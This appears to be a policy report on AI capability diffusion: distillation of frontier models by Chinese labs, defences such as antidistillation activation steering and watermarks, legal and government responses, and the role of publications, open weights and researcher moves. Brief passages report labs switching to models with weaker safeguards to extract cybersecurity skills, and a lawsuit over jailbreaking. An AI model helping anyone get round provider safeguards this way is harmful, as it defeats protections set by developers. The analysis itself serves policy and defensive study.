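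The reduction is probably real, but the estimate leaves out several things. It covers only reasoning, though a lab can also train on finished answers, grades and tasks. It also includes only the extraction Anthropic recognises, so a lab that had found a new method would appear to have stopped. Labs can also switch to models with weaker safeguards. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect Fable's cybersecurity skills, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. An agreement that relied on such defences would therefore need every provider in its member countries to have good ones.

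Even a true 90% cut might not hurt the student much. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, describe the quality a student reaches with this formula:

g(n) = q_max − k / n^t

Here n is the number of tokens the lab collects, q_max is the best quality it could reach with unlimited tokens, k reflects how efficiently it trains, and t, between 0 and 1, sets how fast quality improves with more data. The term k/n^t is the student's shortfall from q_max. Collecting a tenth as many tokens multiplies the shortfall by 10^t, which is about 3.2 if t is 0.5 and 1.26 if t is 0.1. Collecting a hundredth as many multiplies it by 100^t, which is 10 if t is 0.5 and about 1.58 if t is 0.1. The economists chose this form because language models' errors fall in a similar way as training data grows, but they didn't measure t for real distillation campaigns.

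The effect of a 99% cut would also depend on how many exchanges a campaign originally collected. Alibaba might manage with what was left, because 1% of its 151 million exchanges would be about 1.5 million. That is still more than the million or so prompts in a good fine-tuning dataset, though many coding exchanges repeat the same material. The cut would badly hurt a small campaign such as Z.ai's, which would keep about 34,000 exchanges. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

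### Answers that teach badly

Some researchers want to let a suspected distiller keep collecting answers, but make those answers less useful for training. Banning an account alerts the lab behind it, which can then open another. A lab that unknowingly collects poor answers may find out only after it has paid for them and trained on them.

An early method, antidistillation sampling, uses a second model as a stand-in for the student and steers the teacher towards tokens that the stand-in learns poorly from. This takes a lot of extra computing. Another method, DOGe, retrains the teacher, which makes it somewhat worse for all users. Both can produce odd text, such as nonsensical tokens, that a careful lab might notice.

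Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, propose changing only the style of the reasoning. They start from evidence that much of what a small student gains comes from imitating how its teacher lays out an argument. They first have the teacher answer the same prompts normally and in a peculiar style, then take the average difference in its activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. When a detector flags a user, the server adds this difference to the activations as the teacher writes:

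x̃ = x + α · ‖x‖ · v̂

In this formula, x is the original activation, ‖x‖ is its length, v̂ is the style difference scaled to a length of 1, and α is the strength of the change. Multiplying by ‖x‖ keeps the change proportional to the activation's length. The teacher might reason in an informal style, digress into an irrelevant problem, pursue a wrong approach before correcting it, or write in dense jargon. The server switches unpredictably between these styles from one request to the next, so the lab can't simply filter one of them out. Most final answers remain correct, so a lab that checks only those would keep most of the responses.

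Ngo and Chattopadhyay used Google's 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 as the teacher and found that students from several model families consistently learned less, and that the method added little computing time. But their teacher was a small model, and they assumed a working detector rather than building one. A false alarm would also do more harm than one that led to an ordinary refusal, because the customer would get a rambling, jargon-filled explanation with no way of knowing that the provider had made it worse on purpose.

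Many defences of this kind weaken once opponents adapt, and Javaheri and colleagues found that some fail when the lab follows distillation with reinforcement learning. They suggest that defences covering a whole batch of requests could do better than ones that treat each answer separately. Such defences should suit distillation through many accounts, because what matters is how much a model can learn from all the answers together. The provider would still have to work out which accounts belong together.

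### Watermarks

A watermark doesn't prevent distillation, but it can help to prove it afterwards. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each position in the text, and the model slightly favours the tokens in one half. Readers don't notice. Someone with the key can count the favoured tokens and compute

z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

where N is the number of tokens and G the number of favoured ones. Ordinary text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 500 favoured tokens, give or take 16. If it contains 600, z is 6.3, which would almost never happen by chance. A student trained on enough watermarked text can pick up the same preference, and the provider can then test for it in the student's own writing.

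This test would supply evidence from the finished model that it was trained on American outputs, which the public case against the Chinese labs mostly lacks. According to Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July 2026 that the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Bessent may have meant a statistical test like this one, or just that some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which is much weaker evidence. However, Sen and his co-authors cite research in which the student's developer neutralised statistical watermarks by treating either the text before training or the model afterwards.

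### What the law protects

American law gives providers limited protection against distillation. Their clearest claim is usually for breach of contract, because their terms forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a lab that buys transcripts from a vendor may never have accepted the provider's terms. A provider that sues a company in Beijing may also struggle to collect damages.

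Copyright is unlikely to do much to stop distillation. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, so text that a model writes by itself probably isn't protected. Even where copyright applies, it protects the way something is expressed rather than the method behind it, and a distiller mainly wants the method.

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It generally allows a company to study a rival's product and work out how it was made, and a model's answers aren't secret once they're sent to customers. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers trade-secret claims against distillation very unlikely to succeed under current law. Hidden reasoning looks more like a secret than an answer does, since the provider encrypts it and the lab doing the distilling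 obtains it by deception. But the courts have given little guidance. One recent lawsuit made a trade-secret claim based on jailbreaking. Observers thought the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before the court could rule on it.

Providers have a better case over how the labs gained access to their models. LawAI says that using false identities or otherwise evading access limits could support a civil or criminal claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. It also warns that the idea of theft would have no limit if it covered every breach of a provider's terms.

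### The American government's response

The White House memo of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4) creates no penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the memo commits the administration to sharing information about distillation campaigns with American AI companies, helping them coordinate their defences, developing best practices with them and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

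Coordination is difficult because antitrust law restricts what competing companies may agree on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about the antitrust rules was limiting how much they shared. According to Just Security, courts would probably accept a narrow exchange of warning signs and details of fraudulent accounts, but cautious company lawyers will limit it until the government issues guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission solved a similar problem in cybersecurity by declaring that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate information sharing. Congress wrote that position into law a year later.

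The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go further than the memo. The executive branch would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied their accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers, report to Congress 30 days later and update its findings every year for three years. Officials would then vote on whether to add the attackers to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The president could also choose to freeze their property under American jurisdiction. Just Security sees this discretion as an advantage, because the government can offer to hold off on penalties if a lab stops extracting capabilities.

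The required assessment might be as useful as the penalties, because it would have to cover the role distillation plays in each lab's development.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. It still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and get the president's signature. Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

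The administration can act without the bill because the Commerce and Treasury Departments can already restrict foreign companies. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs found to have built their models on "theft". China has warned of countermeasures.

Government penalties could deter distillation. In Sen and colleagues' economic model, a large enough penalty always deters a rival from distilling if detection is reliable. As a simple example, a lab that expects to gain $100 million and has an even chance of being caught should stop once the penalty exceeds $200 million. But the model also predicts that users would pay more, because the leading company can charge monopoly prices without a cheap rival. If detection is unreliable, Sen and colleagues suggest that the leader distil its own model and sell the cheaper version to undercut the rival. This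 might protect the leader's market share, but it would not help an agreement meant to keep an ability scarce.

An outside lab whose government wants it to catch up and is willing to cover its losses could also be less sensitive to penalties than an ordinary company. Severe sanctions would affect American businesses too. Just Security warns that they could disrupt payments and hosting, and would raise difficult questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

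### The case against a ban

Fedasiuk, writing in *War on the Rocks*, supports punishing large-scale fraud but opposes a ban on distillation. Citing an article in *Lawfare*, he argues that a ban is technically unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He also argues that even a successful ban would protect two or three frontier companies and harm every other developer who wants to adapt their work.

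He is right that distillation is too common and too easy to hide for a complete ban to work. A university group that generates a few thousand examples looks much like any other customer, and open research projects depend on text written by models. But an agreement would only need to keep outside labs from collecting frontier reasoning in bulk, and the autumn's results suggest that providers can make this considerably harder without banning the technique. Fedasiuk expects measures against distillation attacks to slow Chinese progress rather than stop it.

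### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

There is some evidence that the defences have begun to slow Chinese labs. On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind schedule (carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible.

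The timing is plausible because Anthropic introduced preserved thinking at the end of August and announced the reduction in harvesting in October, when a model due in November might have needed its fine-tuning data. Anthropic says Z.ai used Claude for example answers and also to clean reasoning traces, score training data and write tasks with their solutions, so losing access could have disrupted several parts of Z.ai's work.

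But the claim about the cause comes from one anonymous person, who didn't say how much of the delay was due to the safeguards. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Someone close to the company might prefer to blame American restrictions rather than its engineering. The model's size could also explain a delay, since GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on, and very large training runs often take longer than planned.

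An American rule that took effect on 19 November, restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, makes it harder to isolate the cause of the delay, though the dates help a little. Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, and the same person said that the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If that account is accurate, the safeguards contributed to a delay of a month or two, and the chip rule could add to it. Z.ai may also have lost time preparing for the rule before it took effect, in which case the safeguards explain even less of the delay.

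Z.ai also kept releasing models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it says can match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights because of a new design. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai made up for some of the delay through its own research.

Moonshot's case is mainly about chips. The company usually leaves about six months between major releases, and people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. This forecast doesn't cover what would happen if Moonshot kept that access but could no longer distil American models.

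## Published research and open-weight models

A lab that loses access to Claude or GPT can still read other developers' papers and download their open-weight models. Both are legal, and the developers can't tell what a reader has learned.

### What each kind of disclosure gives away

A rival usually learns the most from a research paper, because it explains a method and the experiments behind it. Good papers include ablations, in which the researchers remove one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter. Even good papers rarely describe the training data in full or list the attempts that failed.

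The technical reports that developers publish with finished models vary widely in how much they disclose. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by Moonshot's Kimi Team, is far more open. It describes how the team trained the model on text and images together and how the model splits a complex job among several agents working at the same time.

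A lab that downloads an open-weight model can see its exact design and can run, test and retrain it. The files don't show what text the model was trained on or how its developer arrived at the training recipe.

News that something works changes what a rival is willing to try, even if it doesn't reveal the method. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of training can work, and that if it can, each serious attempt has a 20% chance of success. After five failures, Bayes' rule cuts the 10% to 3.5%, and a sixth attempt has only a 0.7% chance of success, so most labs would stop. But if a competitor has shown that this kind of training works, the sixth attempt still has a 20% chance and is probably worth making. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because a second athlete ran a mile in under four minutes within seven weeks of Roger Bannister first doing so.

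### AlphaFold 2

In December 2020, Google's subsidiary DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than any other entry. DeepMind gave a half-hour talk but released no paper or code, and didn't say when it would.

The talk covered the main ideas behind AlphaFold 2. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five. AlphaFold 2 started from raw comparisons of related protein sequences, whereas earlier systems used statistics computed from them. It used attention, the central mechanism in modern language models, to relate distant parts of a protein. It also passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances, refined the final coordinates directly in three dimensions, and learned all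 its settings together from the error in the final structure.

Baek's team at the University of Washington had to work out how to connect these parts. They tried many ways of passing information between the parts and built a network that beat every CASP14 entry except DeepMind's. They then added a third track of their own design, which works in three dimensions alongside the other two, and accuracy rose again.

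Their system, RoseTTAFold, entered a continuous blind test on 15 May 2021, less than six months after DeepMind's talk. The paper appeared on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's. UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* said the university's researchers had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, which somewhat overstated the result. Epoch AI read the average scores off a chart in the paper and got 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match.

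Baek and colleagues suspected that hardware explained some of the difference. Their chips had too little memory for large proteins, so they trained on pieces of 260 amino acids. DeepMind also reported running several chips for days to make a single prediction. RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip, after a search that took about an hour and a half.

The final training run took four weeks on 64 chips, or about 43,000 GPU hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, it would have cost a little over $100,000. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2 used about twice as much compute. Neither figure includes earlier experiments.

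The Washington team was better placed than most to catch up, because it had come second at CASP14 and already had a good system to build on. The protein structures it trained on were also public. A weaker team would have taken longer, as would a strong team that had heard the result but not the talk.

### o1 and the reasoning models

OpenAI gave away less when it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It said that the model had learned through large-scale RL to reason at length before answering. Its charts showed accuracy rising steadily with more RL and with more time to think, and it published a few full reasoning traces as examples. It kept back the algorithm, the practice tasks and the way it scored attempts. Other developers released reasoning models soon afterwards:

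| Model | Developer | Release | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 10 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 | DeepSeek, Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 24 |

Release dates are a poor guide to when a lab understood the method behind o1. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced it within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1, though Anthropic's first reasoning model came out five months later. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the method may have stayed secret for longer before the announcement than after it.

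DeepSeek had to work out how to score the attempts. Many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on a second model that graded each step of the reasoning, or on a search through possible continuations like a chess program's. DeepSeek tried both and reported in its R1 paper that neither worked well for it. It settled on a simpler method that rewarded a correct final answer and the right format. OpenAI's announcement had not ruled out either of the first two methods, but its charts gave DeepSeek good reason to keep looking after they failed.

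DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000 in rented chip time, on top of the $5.6 million for V3, the model R1 was built on. Neither figure includes failed experiments. Epoch AI estimates R1's total compute at 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, but calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

The o1 case is harder to interpret than the AlphaFold 2 case, because the American agencies allege that DeepSeek also trained on OpenAI's outputs. R1-Zero, which was trained without example traces, suggests that DeepSeek could have managed without those outputs. DeepSeek had also published its RL algorithm, GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before o1 was released, so it was already working in this direction.

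Copying became much faster after DeepSeek published its method. Four days after R1's release, Jiayi Pan, a Berkeley student, reported reproducing the basic effect of R1's method in a small model on a number puzzle, for less than $30 of compute. This fell far short of matching R1, but nobody had publicly done even this much in the preceding four months, when researchers had only OpenAI's announcement to work from.

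### How much the leading labs still publish

Frontier companies now publish less about their methods. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes a decline in disclosure, and The Information reported in June 2026 that the companies had moved to share less research. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they reveal about their models, including training data and compute. The average score fell from 58 points to 40, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay publication of strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

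John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues counted papers from all 317 private AI companies that had reached a valuation of $1 billion by 2025. More than half had never led a paper or preprint, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese site ScienceNet. The 317 companies together accounted for about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations in the study, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

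This count makes the industry look more secretive than it is. It leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now put much of their research, and it excludes Google and Meta because they aren't private companies. But AI companies do have reasons for secrecy. 许 cites Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, who says a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company gains little from disclosure. In 2017 Google published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the design, but nobody has paid the company for those patents.

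It is hard to estimate how long methods generally stay secret. AlphaFold 2 and o1 were famous, so many capable people tried to work out how they were made. A better way of cleaning web text attracts no such attention, and a company might keep it secret for years without outsiders knowing there was anything to copy.

### How much progress has come from public work

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures how much less compute a language model needs because of better methods. At 2023 levels of compute, switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from a method DeepMind published in 2022 for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. If the total gain were 10,000-fold, the Transformer would contribute about 760-fold (10,000^0.72) and everything else together about 13-fold.

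Both of these methods were public, so an outside lab could have obtained nearly all the progress measured over this period by reading published research. It would also have needed a lot of compute to benefit, because the gains grow with scale. For a very small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods made training only about 20 times more efficient, a smaller gain than the improvement in chips.

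This result probably exaggerates the importance of public work, since researchers can only test methods they know about. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, avoid this problem by working backwards from test scores. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

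Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and c is its training compute. The term δ_t is the advantage shared by all models released in the same period, ν_j is the advantage shared by all models from one developer, and ε is whatever remains. Tenfold more compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79, which would take a model's score from 50% to 69%. The economists can therefore express any other advantage as the amount of compute that would have the same effect.

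Shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about threefold a year. Differences between developers explained 14 to 18% of the variation in scores. At the frontier, 80 to 90% of performance came from compute, because the compute used for the best models grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Methods mattered more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, and shared and private techniques contributed about equally.

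The private share includes more than secrets, because a developer's advantage in this calculation also reflects the quality of its data and any teacher models it used. Microsoft has the largest advantage, at 60 times the efficiency of small developers, and it trained its small Phi models largely on text from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek is only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers. The calculation also uses data only up to March 2025, so it mostly misses reasoning models, which depend on RL techniques that American companies have described much less fully.

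### Why reading does not replace research

Published research does not let labs skip most of their experiments. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. A paper reports that a method worked on someone else's model and data, so a lab has to test whether it works on its own, and whether a gain in a small model holds in one a hundred times larger.

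Free knowledge could still be valuable despite these budgets, because the two companies might have spent far more without it, and some of their experiments test their own ideas. Epoch AI also cites research on companies in general, which found that a 10% rise in R&D spending by others working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3%. Market value is a crude measure here, but an effect of that size falls far short of offsetting a tenfold difference in compute.

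### Knowledge flows both ways

American labs also learn from Chinese ones, which limits how far published research can close the gap. DeepSeek has published methods that any developer can use, such as GRPO and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for the text it has already read.

Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines, is a well-documented case of an American company using Chinese methods and data. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company released it on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion weights but uses only 41 billion for each token, because every layer sends each token to only six of its 256 small networks, called experts, along with two that process every token. Thinking Machines writes that this design largely follows DeepSeek-V3. The company pre-trained Inkling itself on 45 trillion tokens,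 then began post-training by fine-tuning it on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

That step took a small fraction of the compute, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning with more than 30 million attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and K2.5 scored 51.3%. K2.5 remained ahead on some other tests.

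Outsiders know about K2.5's role because Thinking Machines mentioned it in its announcement. The model card, *Inkling-NVFP4*, gives the number of layers and experts but describes the training data only as partly synthetic. The company's *Training Data Documentation* is just as general. If a company that releases its weights can leave its teacher model out of the official documents, an inspector could hardly rely on such documents to trace what an outside lab had used.

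### Open weights as teachers

An open-weight model removes most of the obstacles that a lab faces when distilling through an API. The lab needs no account, so nobody can ban it. It can read the full reasoning trace and use on-policy distillation. The developer can't take the files back once the lab has downloaded them.

Unlike an API customer, though, the lab has to supply its own chips. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so storing them takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

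A lab can also acquire abilities from an American model this way without querying it. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by Sequoia, an American venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, describes a chain in which Chinese labs allegedly extract capabilities from American models and release the weights of their own models, and Western companies then legally train on the results. If the allegations against Moonshot are true, Inkling may have learned something from Claude or GPT through K2.5. An outside lab in any country could do the same.

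Each step in such a chain probably loses something. If every student kept nine-tenths of its teacher's score, as R1's largest student did in competition mathematics, a student's student would keep about four-fifths of the original teacher's score. RL between the steps can more than make up the loss. In his post, Lambert rejects the idea that labs using open-weight teachers are merely "distillation washing", or disguising what they take from Claude or GPT. He thinks open-weight models may be better teachers because they are easier to modify.

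Sequoia cites figures showing that the share of new adaptations of open models based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. An agreement that stopped only its members from releasing weights would therefore have little effect if China stayed out. The supply could still shrink if China itself limited access. According to Sequoia, Reuters has reported that the Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, but they have announced no decision.

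### What limits on publication could achieve

Members of an agreement could also stop or delay publishing their methods. If shared methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a lab kept six months behind on all of them would need about 1.7 times as much compute. That is a rough upper limit on the effect of a six-month delay, because the lab would rediscover some methods and read about others in papers from non-members.

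*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with little compute catch up with the frontier, reaches a similar conclusion. If leading companies keep their innovations to themselves, smaller developers could take substantially longer to catch up, but they would still do so eventually as long as the whole field shares some progress. The delay could still be useful for an agreement meant to last a few years.

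Physicists tried to withhold dangerous research on nuclear fission, which German chemists had discovered in December 1938. Early in 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, asked colleagues to keep quiet about experiments related to chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway, and the Americans then published theirs. In 1940, with Europe at war, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to delay the sensitive ones. The journals recorded when each paper arrived and printed many of them in 1946, so the authors kept their claim to have been first. One of the printed papers, written in early 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium.

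Secrecy may have hindered Germany's nuclear programme. American physicists withheld their finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. A German measurement made graphite look worse than it was, and the German programme relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much the measurement mattered, since the cost of pure graphite also counted against using it. In the Soviet Union, secrecy had the opposite effect. Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist, noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission. He inferred that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

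Breit's committee had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. It dealt with a small field and a few journals, while anyone can post an AI paper online. Its members also shared an enemy. Most importantly, the physicists hid the result as well as the method, and the public didn't learn that a bomb worked until August 1945. An AI company reveals its result as soon as it sells access to a new model, and its rivals can then query the model. Limits on publication would therefore protect work that members keep out of their products better than the methods behind a model that anyone can use.

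They would also make AI safety research harder. University researchers and small companies need to know how models are trained to find flaws in that training, and many rely on open weights because they can't inspect closed models. An exemption for safety papers would help, but safety research isn't always easy to separate from other AI research. Learning from human feedback began partly as safety research, and OpenAI then used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that openness is the main issue. She thinks AI research can speed up the development of dangerous models whether companies publish it or keep it secret.

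An agreement that required secrecy would also weaken verification, because it would give companies a stronger argument for limiting what inspectors reveal. Companies already cite trade secrets as a reason for such limits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about them.

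Secret methods would also weaken any limit on compute. A cap on the size of a training run restrains capability only if officials know roughly what a run of that size can produce. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate, a run within a cap set in early 2023 could by late 2024 have produced a model that would have needed 7.5 times as much compute when the cap was set. Officials could follow such changes in published papers. If methods were secret, members would have to report them confidentially to an inspectorate, whose records would then be a target for espionage.

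## Researchers who change employer or country

A company can choose not to publish its methods, but the employees who know them can still leave. In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded using written instructions alone. Every successful team had been in personal contact with someone who already had a working laser.

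### What people know that papers leave out

Chinese AI researchers call this knowledge a "recipe". It covers the size of the model, the mix of training data, the order of the training stages and many small tricks, according to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 36Kr feature on China's market for AI staff, republished by 华尔街见闻. Labs find it by trial and error, and one full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan.

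Knowing which experiments failed is therefore valuable. Suppose a lab has ten ideas for a better data mix, only one of them works, and each test costs 30 million yuan (about $4 million). Testing the ideas in random order takes 5.5 tests on average. A new employee who has already seen seven of the ideas fail elsewhere cuts the average to two, which saves 105 million yuan. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts annual pay for elite specialists at up to 20 million yuan, so the savings would cover more than five years of the employee's pay.

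Keeping a large training run going also takes experience. When Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A run can go wrong even when all the hardware is working. If the loss suddenly jumps, engineers have to decide whether to wait, make smaller adjustments to the weights, or return to a saved copy and skip the text that seems to have caused it. A bad decision can waste days of computing on thousands of chips.

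Few people have had this practice. A headhunter told 36Kr that about 200 people in all of China could lead a large pre-training project.

One person rarely knows a whole recipe, however. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that some valuable ideas fit into a few sentences, while a complete training system may need tens of thousands of lines of code. An employee can pass on such an idea in conversation but would find it much harder to memorise the training system. A lab also needs chips, data and good engineers to use either.

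### How quickly the knowledge ages

An advantage from inside information can last from weeks to years. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that the information from a job at a frontier company is worth as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He means information that helps make AI safe, and he considers new algorithms the least important part of it, so the figure may not suit a rival developer. He also gives the example of a much longer lead at OpenAI, which had the work behind o1 by November 2023 and kept it secret for ten months.

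Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. If a new employee brought everything the field was going to learn in the next m months, the employer would need less compute by a factor of

2^(m/8)

That is about 1.2 for a lead of 2.5 months and 2.4 for a lead of ten. These are averages, and a breakthrough like o1 may be worth much more. But the lead shrinks while the employee works out a notice period and moves house, and then while the new lab does a training run of perhaps three months.

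A researcher's general skills stay useful for longer than their knowledge of a former employer's plans. Someone who left Google two years ago no longer knows its plans, but can still organise a large training run and tell a promising experiment from a poor one. If an agreement stopped progress at the labs it covered, the knowledge of those labs' former employees would also stay current for longer, because the labs would not be producing anything newer.

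### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used a catalogue of academic publications to trace the careers of people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. The Hoover Institution published their update in June 2026, with two more papers:

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
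| With known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 people with American ties in the first study, 31 had them for just one year and nine for five years or more. Zegart and Johnston describe a one-way transfer of knowledge to China, but their data suggest that it was mostly a transfer of education. Only 17 of the 499 institutions worldwide that the researchers had been affiliated with were private companies, so there is little sign that DeepSeek got its methods by hiring from American frontier labs. However, the catalogue could have missed some of these hires because many people at those labs never publish.

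Some of the career histories are also probably wrong. The 2025 data place DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and a drug company, and show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, where he is not known to have worked. The catalogue has presumably merged people who share a name. These errors add false foreign ties, so the share who never left China may be higher than the table shows.

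### Who stays in America and who goes back

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degree in China, were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true share going to China could be from about 6% to 17%. Those who went were unusually influential. Two of them founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities.

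More Chinese researchers are also choosing to build their careers at home. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports on a study that traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The study found 41% working in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% three years earlier. The Economist found that in 2025, for the first time, more papers at the conference had lead authors based in China than in either the United States or Europe.

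China's education ministry recorded 535,600 students returning in 2025 and 570,600 leaving, according to Bloomberg. Those figures cover every subject, so they are weak evidence about AI researchers. Even the NeurIPS figures are only a loose guide to who can build a frontier model, since most NeurIPS authors have never run a training project on thousands of chips.

### From American labs to Chinese companies

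Wu Yonghui was a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, where he worked on Gemini. In 2025 he took over Seed, the AI research division of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. According to 华尔街见闻, ByteDance's founder spent eight months recruiting him. The previous head of Seed had built search, recommendation and advertising systems but had not trained a large language model before taking the job.

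Yao Shunyu, who worked on AI agents at OpenAI, moved to Tencent, as KrASIA reports, and Tencent put him in charge of its model team. Chinese headhunters now use such cases in their pitch: at OpenAI a researcher is one of several hundred, but in China the same person could run the whole project. (A different Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, which shows how easily a database could confuse two careers.)

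Yang Zhilin took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and spent time at Google's and Facebook's AI labs before returning to China, where he founded Moonshot in 2023. He is one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample.

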